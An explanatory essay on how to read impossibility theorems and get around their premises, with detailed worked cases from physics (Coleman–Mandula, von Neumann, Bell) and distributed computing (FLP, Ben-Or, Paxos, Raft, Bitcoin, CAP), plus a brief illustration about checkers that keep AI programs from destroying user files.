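# Impossibility theorems in AI alignment: how to read them and how to work around them

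## What an impossibility theorem proves, and what it leaves open

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing satisfying certain stated assumptions can meet a stated goal. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved such theorems about voting rules, networks of computers, systems of logic, ciphers and programs that check other programs. Physicists also have many, which they call no-go theorems. More recently, researchers have proved or announced impossibility theorems about AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Some concern whether anyone can verify that a system is safe, and others concern whether one system can serve many people with conflicting wishes.

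In the older fields, people still hold elections, run databases on several continents and check programs for bugs, despite the impossibility theorems. They can do so because every such theorem depends on premises, some of which can be dropped. A premise is any assumption the proof uses, stated or unstated. It may concern the world, the permitted methods, the mathematics or the goal.

A toy case has the same form as the famous ones:

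Two children must share three coins equally without cutting any. If each child gets *n* coins, then 2*n* = 3, and no whole number *n* satisfies that.

These two lines prove that four statements cannot all hold: there are three coins, the children take all of them, the shares are equal, and the coins stay whole. They don't show which of the four is false. The children could leave a coin on the table, since nobody had said they must take all three. They could change one coin for smaller ones. They could also toss the third coin and let the winner keep it, so that each gets a coin and a half on average. Whether any of this helps depends on why they wanted equal shares. If each child needs a coin and a half for the bus home, the loser of the toss won't have enough for the fare.

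### Five kinds of premise

The philosopher of science Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, sorted what goes into a no-go theorem in physics into five elements. There is a goal, G. There are physical assumptions, P, and a mathematical structure, M, which represents those assumptions and supplies the tools for the derivation. The derivation takes place in a framework, F, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model. Finally there are background assumptions, B, which are pieces of well-supported physics that the derivation does not use but that its result may contradict. A no-go result exists when a consequence of P, expressed through M within F, contradicts either G or B. The possible responses are then

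¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M,

where ¬ means "give up" and ∨ means "or". Dardashti intends the formula as a map of options rather than strict logic, because the elements depend on one another and a change in one usually forces changes elsewhere.

In practice people tend to take the first option and drop the goal, or reject whichever physical assumption they like least. Dardashti thinks they neglect the mathematics. Experiments can support a physical assumption such as the conservation of energy. They can also show that a certain mathematical structure doesn't fit the data, but that doesn't rule out any more general structure, and nobody has a complete list of those. So Dardashti recommends reading a no-go theorem, at least at first, as a "go theorem", a guide to where one might look next.

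Two details of this analysis also matter in nearly every case outside physics. First, a premise may combine two weaker ones, in which case giving up one of them is enough to avoid the impossibility. Second, if a goal G implies a weaker goal G′, a proof that G is impossible does not rule out G′. A relaxation is a weaker version of a requirement or premise, adopted so that the goal can be met, and many relaxations replace G with a weaker goal such as G′.

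### The algebra that Coleman and Mandula left out

Dardashti's main example comes from the particle physics of the 1960s. External symmetries are changes in space and time, such as moving or rotating everything, that leave the laws of physics unchanged. Internal symmetries swap one kind of particle for another, such as a proton for a neutron. It is easy to combine the two so that neither affects the other, which is called a direct product, but physicists wanted a combination in which the order of an internal and an external operation makes a difference.

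They had two reasons. First, if the proton–neutron exchange commutes with shifts in space and time (the order makes no difference), the two particles must have the same mass, but their masses differ slightly. If the exchange instead failed to commute in a suitable way, by an amount *c*, then m_p² = m_n² − c², and experiment could fix *c*. Second, a mixed symmetry might unify particles with different spins in one family.

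The results went the other way. William McGlinn proved a first obstacle in 1964 by algebra alone. A year later Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh dropped McGlinn's strongest assumption and found that mixtures do exist mathematically, but argued that they make no physical sense. One kind, for example, needs more than four dimensions of translation. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula moved the question into the theory of scattering and proved that, under five conditions, only the direct product is possible. Roughly, the conditions were that:

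- the symmetries include those of special relativity;
- only finitely many kinds of particle lie below any given mass;
- scattering varies smoothly, in a precise sense, with energy and momentum transfer;
- particles do scatter off each other at almost all energies;
- the generators of the symmetry have a certain technical form.

Coleman and Mandula called the last condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that someone would get rid of it.

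Attempts to combine the symmetries more or less ended there. Yet between 1971 and 1974 three groups combined them: Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow, Dmitry Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino. None of them set out to get around the theorem, and none of their first papers mentioned it. They had dropped a premise that was not on the list of five. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that symmetries form a Lie algebra, whose rules use commutators, AB − BA. The three groups used what mathematicians call a graded Lie algebra, whose rules also use anticommutators, AB + BA, and the result is now called supersymmetry. Mathematicians had described such algebras in the mid-1950s, a decade before the theorem.

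Whether supersymmetry exists in nature is a separate question. *Generalization of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem to Higher Dimension* recounts that Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius soon reused most of the ideas in the old proof to put severe restrictions on the supersymmetries possible under the wider algebra. The result was another impossibility theorem, with a weaker premise and a narrower conclusion than the first.

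### Von Neumann's proof and ninety years of argument

Everyone now agrees on which premise of Coleman and Mandula's theorem failed, but people still dispute which one failed in John von Neumann's proof against hidden variables. For most measurements, quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of the possible results. Hidden variables would be further facts about a particle that determine each result in advance. In a 1932 book, von Neumann derived from four assumptions that no such facts could underlie the quantum probabilities.

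The trouble is the assumption that the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when the quantities can't be measured together. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) repeats a simple example from the physicist John Bell. Measuring the spin of a certain kind of particle along one axis, in suitable units, gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along a second axis at right angles to the first. Measuring the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the two in quantum mechanics gives +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fixed all three values for a single particle, and the sum rule held for that particle, then ±√2 would have to equal −2, 0 or 2.

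So the four assumptions exclude hidden variables. But the philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann objected in 1935, and Bell again in 1966, that quantum mechanics requires the sum rule only for averages over many particles, not for each hidden state. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, defend this criticism and find it baffling that von Neumann never considered giving up the sum rule. The physicist David Bohm published a working hidden-variables theory in 1952, yet in 1963 Josef Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron still called von Neumann's proof an "early and rather decisive answer".

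Bub thinks that the critics misread the proof. He reads von Neumann as using the sum rule to define a "sum" for quantities that nobody can measure together, and as concluding only that hidden variables would break the link between physical quantities and the mathematical operators that represent them. Bohm's theory does break that link. In it, a particle at rest can yield a large momentum when someone measures it, because the measurement disturbs its motion. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees with Bub and adds that leading physicists of the 1950s understood this limited result well. Mermin and Schack answer that another of the four assumptions already defines the sum, so the sum rule is a real constraint that one can reject.

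Both camps accept the derivation and agree that theories like Bohm's are possible. They disagree about whether one line of the proof is a premise or a definition. Mermin and Schack have the stronger argument here, because von Neumann's own assumptions provide a second definition of the sum. But Dieks's quotations show that von Neumann claimed less for the proof than others later did. He wrote that hidden variables would require changing the theory "in essential respects", which is a much weaker claim than that they are impossible.

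Bell proved a stronger theorem in 1964, and physicists are still trying out changes to its premises. The theorem shows that a certain measure of correlation between distant particles cannot exceed 2 if no influence travels faster than light and each particle pair carries a single hidden state that determines the result of every possible measurement. Quantum mechanics reaches 2√2. Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa (2026), in *Bell's go theorem*, take Dardashti's neglected route. They keep the premises about causes, in a restated form, and replace the mathematics, so that no hidden state determines the results of measurements that nobody could perform together. Their models reach 2√2, but they also reach every value up to 4, the arithmetic maximum. Dropping a premise usually has a drawback, and here the drawback is that the causal premise by itself no longer limits the correlations at all.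 Even a ban on faster-than-light signals, which follows from the causal premise in Bell's framework, has to be added separately.

### What Lynch found the proofs were good for

Computer scientists have another reason to care about such theorems, since they have to decide what to build. Nancy Lynch of MIT tried to read every impossibility proof in distributed computing, where separate processes cooperate although each has only part of the information. Lynch found over a hundred, and concluded in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989) that they all use one idea: a process that has the same information in two situations will behave the same way in both. The prover looks for two situations that some process can't tell apart but that require different behavior.

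The obvious use of an impossibility result is to show people when to stop looking for an algorithm. Lynch doubted that systems developers would stop, but did not think this made them obstinate, since their goals are somewhat flexible. A developer who cannot guarantee something absolutely may settle for "sufficiently high probability", and because of the theorem must then state more exactly what the system achieves.

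Lynch thought the process of working on a proof mattered even more. One can design an algorithm with only a loose idea of the problem, but proving that no algorithm exists requires an exact statement of the problem and of the permitted methods. That statement is hard to get right. For example, if it requires a system to grant every request for a shared printer but omits that users must give the printer back, the task is impossible for the silly reason that one user could keep the printer forever.

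Lynch reported that intuitions about whether a problem would yield an algorithm or an impossibility proof had been wrong about half the time, and advised alternating between the two. Several algorithms came from failed impossibility proofs. For example, Lynch and colleagues were studying *n* processes that take turns using a resource and communicate through a single shared variable. They had proved, with one technical restriction, that the variable needs at least *n*/2 possible values to guarantee that no process waits forever. They expected to raise that bound to *n*, because it seemed that each process would need its own value to record its presence. Every attempted proof failed, but studying why showed them what an algorithm would have to look like, and they found one that used only about *n*/2 values.

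Lynch called this a "counterexample algorithm", one that refutes a conjecture of impossibility but that nobody would want to run. Another such algorithm concerned the reliable delivery of messages over a channel that loses packets. Lynch, Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete had proved a version of this impossible when the channel has only a limited stock of packet labels. Their proof assumed that, when all goes well, each message needs no more than some fixed number of packets. The theorem depended on this assumption, which had looked like a technicality. Other researchers found an algorithm that works without it, but that sends more and more packets for each later message. A network engineer could hardly give up the fixed limit, though, since a network that slows down forever is of little use.

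### What goals and checks can require

The goals in these theorems often combine safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates both with traffic lights. The junction violates a safety property if the north–south and east–west lights are green at the same time, and a liveness property if one light stays red forever.

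Safety and liveness properties fail in different ways. A safety violation happens at an identifiable moment and can't be undone. A liveness violation has no such moment, just as a driver at a red light can never be sure, however long the wait, that it won't change in another minute. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining liveness* that every property of a system's behavior, on their formal definitions, is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction matters because safety alone is easy to achieve. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. Many impossibility theorems apply only when the system must also be useful.

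Similarly, a checking method is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property in question, and complete if it approves every system that has it. A doorman at a bar for adults is sound if he never lets in a child, and complete if he lets in every adult. If he insists on a passport, he is sound, forgeries aside, but not complete, because he turns away adults who left theirs at home. He would also be sound but not complete if he turned everyone away.

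Authors use "sound" and "complete" differently, so it helps to check which sense each one means. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University swaps the two meanings in its guidance on code-checking tools: a "complete" tool finds every violation, and a "sound" one raises no false alarms.

### Ways round

Practitioners who meet an impossibility theorem have a fairly small stock of responses.

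- Restrict the environment. The FLP theorem, about agreement among computers that may crash, assumes that messages can take arbitrarily long. A designer who can count on a time limit is outside it.
- Randomize. Lynch lists several algorithms that toss coins to get round limits on algorithms that do not.
- Use more information. Arrow's theorem on voting concerns procedures that see only how each voter ranks the options, and a procedure that also collects grades or scores has more to work with.
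- Accept "don't know" as an answer. A checker can then stay sound by declining to approve the cases it cannot settle.
- Restrict the class of systems. A question is undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly for every object in a class. A smaller class may well have such a procedure. Likewise a worst-case result, which concerns the hardest input in a class, may say little about the inputs that turn up.
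- Attack an unproved assumption. Some theorems are conditional results: they hold only if, say, a certain computation is as hard as most experts believe. If it turns out to be easy, the proof is still valid but no longer shows that anything is impossible.
- Change the goal.

The last of these is the most powerful and the easiest to misuse. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, describe a case where it was appropriate. In the mid-1990s the US Forest Service had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease in the Shoshone National Forest. An oil company, local industries and government units all wanted different plans. Read strictly, Arrow's theorem leaves no fair way to combine their rankings. But the agency only needed a plan that the parties would regard as fair enough not to challenge, rather than a rule for turning every conceivable set of rankings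 into a collective one. Involving the parties in the planning helped to produce such a plan. Freeborn and colleagues compare a theorem's premises to the dials of a combination lock. The proof shows that one setting does not open the lock, but people who treat every premise as "sacrosanct" never try another setting.

### Two mistakes

One mistake, then, is to give up on a goal because a theorem rules it out, when one of the theorem's premises is optional. Physicists made this mistake for several years after Coleman and Mandula's theorem, even though the algebra needed to get around it had already been published in mathematics journals.

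The opposite mistake is to dismiss a theorem because one of its premises can be dropped, when that premise was part of what people wanted. In AI, a workaround should preserve the safety requirement, meaning the original, informal idea of what the system must never do. Suppose the requirement is that an AI system's programs never destroy a user's files, and someone proves that no checker can settle this correctly for every program. A developer responds with a checker that rejects any program containing a delete command. This checker is fast and always gives an answer, and the theorem does not rule it out, but it approves a program that overwrites every file with zeros.

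Another developer's checker approves only programs that run inside a sealed folder with no access to the user's files. It rejects many harmless programs, and users will complain. This developer gave up completeness to protect the files, which the first developer left at risk.

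## Agreement among computers that may crash: the FLP theorem

A bank keeps its accounts on several computers in different cities. When a customer transfers money, the computers involved must either all record the transfer or all discard it. Otherwise money appears or vanishes. Database engineers call this the commit problem. It is one case of consensus, in which computers that may start with different values must settle on a single one. Theorists usually allow only two values, 0 and 1, and say that a computer "decides" when it writes one of them in a place it can never overwrite.

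Aspnes, in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, lists three conditions for a correct protocol:

- Agreement: all computers that decide choose the same value.
- Termination: every computer that doesn't crash eventually decides.
- Validity: the chosen value is one that some computer started with.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Any two of the three are easy to get. For example, agreement and validity hold if no computer ever decides, and agreement and termination hold if every computer always decides 0.

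Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol guarantees all three if messages can take arbitrarily long and one computer may crash. A protocol is deterministic if a computer's state and the message it has just received determine what it does next. The result is usually called FLP, after their initials.

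Most of the theorem's assumptions make agreement easier. The network never loses, garbles or duplicates a message. At most one computer fails, and it fails by stopping, not by sending false messages. The requirements are also weak. It is enough that some computer eventually decides, and validity requires only that 0 and 1 both be possible outcomes. Because the theorem proves impossibility under these easy conditions, the result also holds under harder ones. Only the timing assumptions make agreement difficult. There is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a computer runs, and the computers have no synchronized clocks and cannot detect that another has stopped.

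### Slow or dead?

If every reply had to arrive within a second, a computer could send a question, wait a second and treat silence as proof of a crash. Without a time limit, it can't tell whether the other computer has crashed or its reply is still on the way. A protocol that always waits for the silent computer will wait forever if that computer has crashed, so a protocol that guarantees termination must at some point go ahead without it. But the silent computer may still be running, with its messages on the way, and may be about to act on information that the others lack.

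The proof turns this difficulty into a strategy for an imaginary opponent, the scheduler, who chooses which message arrives next. The scheduler can hold back any message for any length of time, as long as every message to a working computer arrives in the end. Call the system "undecided" while both outcomes are still possible, and "settled" once only one is, even if no computer has decided yet. (The usual terms are bivalent and univalent.)

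The first step is to show that some starting position is undecided. With three computers, we can line up the starting positions 000, 001, 011 and 111. Under ordinary validity, 000 must lead to 0 and 111 must lead to 1. If none of the four were undecided, two neighbors in the line would have different outcomes. Suppose 001 leads to 0 and 011 leads to 1. These positions differ only in the value of the middle computer. If that computer crashes before it sends anything, the other two must still decide, and they have the same information in both cases, so they make the same decision. At least one of the two positions is therefore undecided.

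The second step shows that the scheduler can keep the system undecided. Suppose a message *m* is waiting for computer P. The scheduler must eventually deliver *m* without settling the outcome, perhaps by delivering other messages first. Suppose this is impossible because delivering *m* always settles the outcome, whichever messages come before it. Both outcomes are still possible, so delivering *m* would settle the outcome as 0 at some points and as 1 at others. There must then be a point where delivering *m* immediately leads to 0, but delivering one other message *m*′ first and then *m* leads to 1 (or the reverse, for which the argument is the same).

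If *m*′ is for a different computer, each computer receives the same message in either order, so the system ends up in the same state. That state can't be settled on both 0 and 1.

So *m*′ must also be for P, and the outcome depends on which message P receives first. Now suppose P stops responding before either arrives. The other computers can't wait forever, since P may have crashed, so eventually one of them decides. Suppose it decides 0. P was only slow, so the scheduler can now deliver *m*′ and then *m*, which should settle the outcome on 1, but a computer has already decided 0. If it had decided 1, delivering *m* alone would have led to the same contradiction, because that should settle the outcome on 0. The scheduler can therefore always deliver *m* and leave the system undecided.

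The scheduler puts the computers in a queue and repeats this step forever. Each time, it delivers the oldest message for the computer at the front while keeping the system undecided, then moves that computer to the back. Every message eventually arrives and every computer keeps working, but none ever decides.

No computer crashes in this endless run. The proof uses only the possibility of a crash, which means the others must be able to continue without P.

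Lynch came to prefer a later version of the argument, by Michael Bridgeland and Ronald Watro. They showed that any protocol that works when nothing fails, and whose outcome is undecided at the start, can reach a point where one computer, the "decider", could bring about either outcome by itself. If the decider stops sending messages at that point, the other computers can't tell whether it has already chosen. This version also gives a positive result about protocols that don't have to survive crashes.

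### How engineers took it

Lynch (2025) recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* that some leading researchers had to go over the finished proof several times before they believed it. Systems researchers had been designing commit protocols and arguing informally that they were correct, and the theorem implied that some of those arguments were wrong. Fischer and colleagues noted that all the asynchronous commit protocols then in use seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period during which one slow computer could make the whole protocol wait indefinitely. The theorem showed that every such protocol must have one.

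According to Lynch's 1989 survey, one designer's reaction was "of course". When other designers learned that their system could not guarantee what they believed it did, they kept the system and corrected the description.

That was a reasonable response, because the theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often an endless run would occur. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* points out that engineers can make the chance of such a run as small as they like. Fischer and colleagues ended their paper by calling for more realistic assumptions about timing and for weaker requirements. They also gave a protocol that works if a majority of the computers are alive at the start and none crashes after that. This drops the premise that a crash can come at any moment, but few real systems can rule out crashes during a run.

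### Tossing coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, dropped the premise that the computers are deterministic. The protocol works as long as fewer than half of them crash. Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) gives a compact version for 2*f* + 1 computers of which *f* may crash. With five computers and up to two crashes, each round goes like this:

1. Each computer sends its current value to all five, itself included, and waits for three such messages. It can't wait for more, because two computers may be dead.
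2. If the three values are the same, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank.
3. It waits for three of these second messages. If all three propose the same value, it decides on that value. If only some of them do, it adopts the value for the next round. If all three are blank, it tosses a coin for its next value.

Two computers can't propose different values in the same round. Each would need matching reports from three of the five computers, so at least one computer would have reported both 0 and 1. If one computer decides, three computers have proposed its value. Any other computer receives messages from three of the five, so it receives one from at least one of those proposers and adopts the same value. In the next round, every computer still running decides on that value. This argument doesn't depend on the results of the coin flips, so they can't make two computers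 disagree.

The coins matter only when the votes are split. Five fair coins all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so if all five computers have to toss, they take 16 rounds on average to match. A lucky order of messages can produce agreement sooner. For *n* computers the average is 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is 512 for ten computers and 524,288 for twenty.

A scheduler that sees the coin tosses and orders messages accordingly may cause longer delays. Almost thirty years after the protocol appeared, Aguilera and Toueg published what they believe is the first full proof that it works against such a scheduler even if just under half the computers crash (*The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, 2012). They group the rounds in pairs. With *n* computers, a pair involves at most 2*n* tosses, and whatever the scheduler does, some sequence of results forces a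 decision. Each pair therefore has at least a 1 in 2²ⁿ chance of producing a decision, or 1 in 1,024 for five computers, and the expected number of rounds grows no faster than 2²ⁿ.

Ben-Or already knew that the protocol could take exponentially long, but also proved that the expected number of rounds stays constant as the number of computers, *N*, grows, if they run in step and at most about √*N* of them fail. When *N* computers each flip a coin, the gap between heads and tails is typically around √*N*, so this many failures often can't hide which side is ahead.

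Letting all the computers see the same coin can speed up some protocols, but it can stop Ben-Or's from ever ending. Aguilera and Toueg found that this can happen if a third or more of the computers may crash. The scheduler holds some computers back in the previous round until the new coin is visible, and then steers them to the opposite value. The protocol then has a probability of at least 1/2 of never ending. Michael Rabin's protocol, also from 1983, uses a shared coin successfully and takes constant expected time even when some computers send false messages.

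Ben-Or's protocol still has endless runs, as the theorem requires, but they have probability zero, like a fair coin landing heads forever. Aspnes explains that they can't disappear, because if the protocol ended in every run, replacing each toss with a fixed result would give a deterministic protocol that always ends, which the theorem rules out.

Aspnes also shows why it doesn't help to weaken agreement in the same way, by requiring it only with probability 1. If two computers disagree, they do so after finitely many steps, and so after finitely many tosses. Any particular finite series of tosses has a probability above zero, so if disagreement can happen at all, its probability is also above zero. A protocol that reaches agreement with probability 1 therefore always reaches it.

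### Assuming the network will settle down

Engineers can't simply set a limit on how long messages take and declare any slower computer dead, though the premise that messages can take arbitrarily long is the one most would question, since theirs usually arrive in milliseconds. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer noted that if the limit is too short, the protocol may soon class every computer as faulty, and the definition of consensus doesn't restrict what faulty computers decide.

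"Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" proposes two weaker assumptions about message delays, either of which is enough to make agreement possible. In one, a limit on delays exists but nobody knows what it is. In the other, the limit is known but starts to hold only at some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time. Before then, messages may be late or lost. Afterward, the limit has to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish.

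A protocol that works under the second assumption must also preserve agreement when the network never settles. Suppose it let two computers disagree at some moment while the network was unsettled. The network could still settle after that moment, so the same disagreement could occur in a run that satisfies the assumption, and the protocol would not work under it. Termination is different, because the protocol can delay a decision until the network settles.

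If a known timing limit always holds, consensus can survive any number of crashes. But under partial synchrony, a protocol needs at least 2*t* + 1 computers to survive *t* crashes, so a majority must stay up. Ben-Or's protocol has the same restriction for a similar reason. If half the computers could crash, each half might treat the other as crashed and decide without it.

### Guessing who has crashed

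In the 1990s, Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* dropped the premise that computers get no information about crashes. It gave each computer a failure detector, a component that lists the computers it suspects of having crashed. The list can be wrong, but the paper showed that consensus is possible even with detectors that never stop making mistakes.

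Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, then worked out how little information a failure detector can provide and still make consensus possible when a majority of computers stay up. Each crashed computer must eventually be permanently suspected by at least one working computer, and at least one working computer must eventually stop being suspected by any other. The detector may keep wrongly suspecting the rest of the working computers. They also proved that any detector that makes consensus possible must provide at least as much information as this one, which makes it impossible to get around the FLP theorem with a weaker detector.

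No one can build such a detector on a network with unlimited delays, because the two theorems would then contradict each other. In practice, engineers build detectors from timeouts, and Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* accordingly treat them in most systems as an abstraction of time. Chandra and Toueg's assumption is therefore closer to that of Dwork and colleagues than it looks, but it lets a designer prove a protocol correct before dealing with timeouts. Aguilera and Toueg have also combined detectors with coin tosses, in a protocol that finishes quickly if the detector works and falls back on the tosses if it doesn't.

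### Paxos and Raft

The protocol of Dwork and colleagues was a precursor of Leslie Lamport's Paxos, which engineers have adapted for many large data systems. Paxos makes a series of numbered attempts to choose a value. The leader of an attempt first asks the other computers to promise to ignore all lower-numbered attempts. Each one that promises also reports the last value it accepted, if any. Once a majority have promised, the leader must propose the reported value with the highest attempt number. It can propose a value of its own only if none of them reported one. A value is final when a majority have accepted it in the same attempt.

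Suppose A, B and C accept the value *x* in attempt 1 and the leader then crashes. The leader of attempt 2 receives messages only from C, D and E. Any two majorities of five computers overlap, so at least one of these three must have accepted *x*. Here it is C, so the new leader has to propose *x* again. This argument holds however long the messages take to arrive.

Termination, however, can fail. Leader 1 gathers its promises, but before its proposal arrives, leader 2 gathers promises under a higher number, so the others ignore leader 1's proposal. Leader 1 then tries again with a still higher number and blocks leader 2 in the same way, and this can repeat forever. In *Randomized Consensus*, Michael tells students who hope that Paxos escapes the FLP theorem that "Paxos doesn't save us". A sensible implementation makes the leaders wait before retrying, which works when messages arrive reasonably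 promptly.

Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout designed Raft, published in 2014, to be easy to understand. It divides time into numbered terms with at most one leader each. The leader sends regular signals, and a computer that receives none for a certain time starts a new term and asks for votes. Each computer votes once per term and refuses any candidate whose record of past entries is less up to date than its own. A new entry becomes final when the leader of the current term has stored it on a majority of the computers. Each computer picks its waiting time at random, for instance between 150 and 300 milliseconds, to keep candidates from repeatedly splitting the vote.

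Raft thus uses a clock and something like a coin, but only to make progress. If the waiting time is too short for a slow network, the computers hold needless elections and the service stalls. An old leader may keep acting as leader, but it can't make anything final without a majority. If three of the five computers are down, the other two can only wait. Both protocols assume that computers never send false messages and that saved data survives a crash.

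### Bitcoin gives up something else

Paxos and Raft need a list of the computers taking part, since otherwise nobody knows what a majority is. Bitcoin has no such list. Anyone can join, so one person could pose as a million computers. The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, by an unknown author using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, therefore replaced votes with computing power. Computers race to solve a puzzle, and about every ten minutes a winner adds a block of payments to a chain. Everyone treats the longest chain, meaning the one that took the most computing work to build, as the true record.

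Sometimes two computers finish a block at nearly the same time, and for a while different parts of the network have different records. An attacker can also cause this on purpose by paying a merchant, collecting the goods, and then publishing a longer chain, prepared in secret, that leaves the payment out. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker who has a share *q* of the computing power and is *z* blocks behind ever catches up with probability (*q*/*p*)ᶻ, where *p* = 1 − *q* is everyone else's share, or with certainty if *q* is at least one half.

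The merchant's risk is greater than this formula suggests, because the attacker also makes progress while the merchant waits. For an attacker with 10% of the computing power, Nakamoto put the probability of a reversal at 20% after one block, 5% after two and 0.024% after six. (Nakamoto approximated one step, and an exact calculation gives about 0.059% after six blocks.) For an attacker with 30% of the power, the probability is 18% after five blocks and 4% after ten, and the merchant must wait for 24 blocks to bring it below 0.1%. The probability never reaches zero, however long the merchant waits.

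Suppose a broken cable cuts the network in two for a day. With Raft, the smaller part stops making entries final, and nothing needs correcting when the cable is fixed. With Bitcoin, both parts keep adding blocks. When they reconnect, everyone drops the chain with less work behind it, along with any payments in it that conflict with the other chain. Nakamoto's figures don't cover this case, because they assume that blocks spread quickly. Both systems rely on a reasonably prompt network, but when it fails, Raft's users have to wait, while some of Bitcoin's users may lose money they thought they had received.

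A bank is usually better off when its computers stall than when they disagree. A customer whose transfer hangs can try again later, but if two branches disagree about a balance, both may pay out the same money before anyone notices. But a merchant who sells coffee for bitcoin may sensibly accept a small risk that the payment will be reversed to avoid an hour's wait.

Another, gentler way to weaken agreement is to let the computers start with real numbers and require only that they end up close together. Lynch and colleagues showed in the 1980s that a deterministic protocol can then guarantee both closeness and termination with no limit on delays. In each round, every computer discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest. This works for clocks and thermometers, but not for bank transfers, which must be recorded in full or not at all.

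Some systems can tolerate neither waiting nor disagreement. Lamport, Marshall Pease and Robert Shostak's early work on consensus concerned altimeter readings on aircraft, where one altimeter might fail. A pilot about to land can't wait for delayed messages. Such a system needs hardware that guarantees limits on delays, so the FLP theorem doesn't apply to it. With those limits, four computers can agree in two rounds of messages even if one of them sends false readings. Three computers can't guarantee agreement if one of them is faulty in this way, and Anna Karlin and Andrew Yao proved that even with coin tosses they can't achieve it with a probability above two thirds.

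## Consistency and availability in split networks: the CAP theorem

The FLP theorem assumes that every message eventually arrives. Real networks lose messages, and a fault sometimes splits a network into parts that can't reach each other. Engineers call this a partition. Companies keep copies of the same data in several places, partly so that a fire in one building doesn't destroy it. During a partition, someone may change one copy while the computers that hold the others can't learn of the change.

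Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran into this problem in the mid-1990s while building search engines and other large web services. Revenue and contracts depended on keeping the services running, so Brewer's group often chose to give customers data that might be out of date. In a talk in 2000, Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance ("CAP") together. Researchers had known of the conflict since the 1970s, as Kleppmann (2015) points out in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, but the growth of the web made it important to many more companies.

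In 2002 Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, turned the conjecture into a theorem. They defined the three terms as follows:

- Consistency: the service behaves as if a single computer held the only copy of the data and handled requests one at a time. Once a change is complete, every later read must show it. (The technical name is linearizability.)
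- Availability: every request that reaches a working computer gets a response. There is no time limit.
- Partition tolerance: the other two conditions hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

Consistency is a safety property and availability is a liveness property. As with agreement among computers, either is trivial without the other.

### Two servers and one balance

Suppose servers in Boston and Denver each hold a copy of a bank balance of $100, and the link between them fails. A customer withdraws $80 in Boston. The Boston server has to respond, so it completes the withdrawal and records a balance of $20. The customer's husband then asks for the balance in Denver, where the server also has to respond. It has received the same messages as if nobody had withdrawn anything, in which case $100 would be correct, so it wrongly answers $100.

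That completes the proof. Like those in Lynch's survey, it depends on a computer that can't tell two situations apart. Clocks may let the Denver server detect that messages are missing, but not what the messages contained, so the impossibility remains.

Clocks help while the network is working. Gilbert and Lynch showed that without them, a server that always responds will sometimes give an old balance even if no message is lost, because it can't distinguish a lost message from a late one. If the server has a clock and the longest possible delay is known, it can wait that long for an update and use its own copy only if none arrives.

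Suppose the husband also wants to withdraw $80. If the Denver server blocks the withdrawal until the link is back, the records stay correct, but he may be left without cash. If it allows the withdrawal, the couple will have taken $160 from an account that held $100, and the bank will have to recover $60.

Banks would rather delay a transfer than record it wrongly, but they let cash machines keep working after losing contact with the bank because, as Brewer explained in 2012, working machines bring in revenue. A disconnected machine can still pay out up to a limit, perhaps $200, which limits the bank's loss. Once the connection returns, the bank reconciles its records and charges a fee to anyone who overdrew. It may even charge a customer whose balance was below zero for only an afternoon before a deposit elsewhere covered it, although the machine could not have warned that customer.

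### "Pick two of three"

Cables break, so a designer cannot prevent every network partition. Engineers usually learned the theorem as "pick two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance", which wrongly suggests that they can pick the first two and decline partitions. Kleppmann calls partition tolerance an assumption about the network, not a feature of an algorithm. An algorithm designed on the assumption that partitions never happen may do anything when one does, including delete data.

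Other designers reasoned that because they wanted availability, they had to give up consistency. The University of Washington's lecture notes *The CAP theorem* call this a common misinterpretation and quote the database researcher Michael Stonebraker's complaint that the theorem encourages engineers to make "awful decisions". These designers gave up consistency even while the network was working, to prepare for splits that happen rarely.

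In 2012 Brewer agreed that the slogan had always been misleading. He had meant it to persuade designers to consider databases that were not perfectly consistent. The theorem only rules out having both perfect consistency and perfect availability during a partition. A system can have both while the network is whole, and during a partition its designer can choose between them separately for each operation. For example, an online shop can accept an order immediately and charge the card after the link is back, and the customer won't notice that anything was unavailable.

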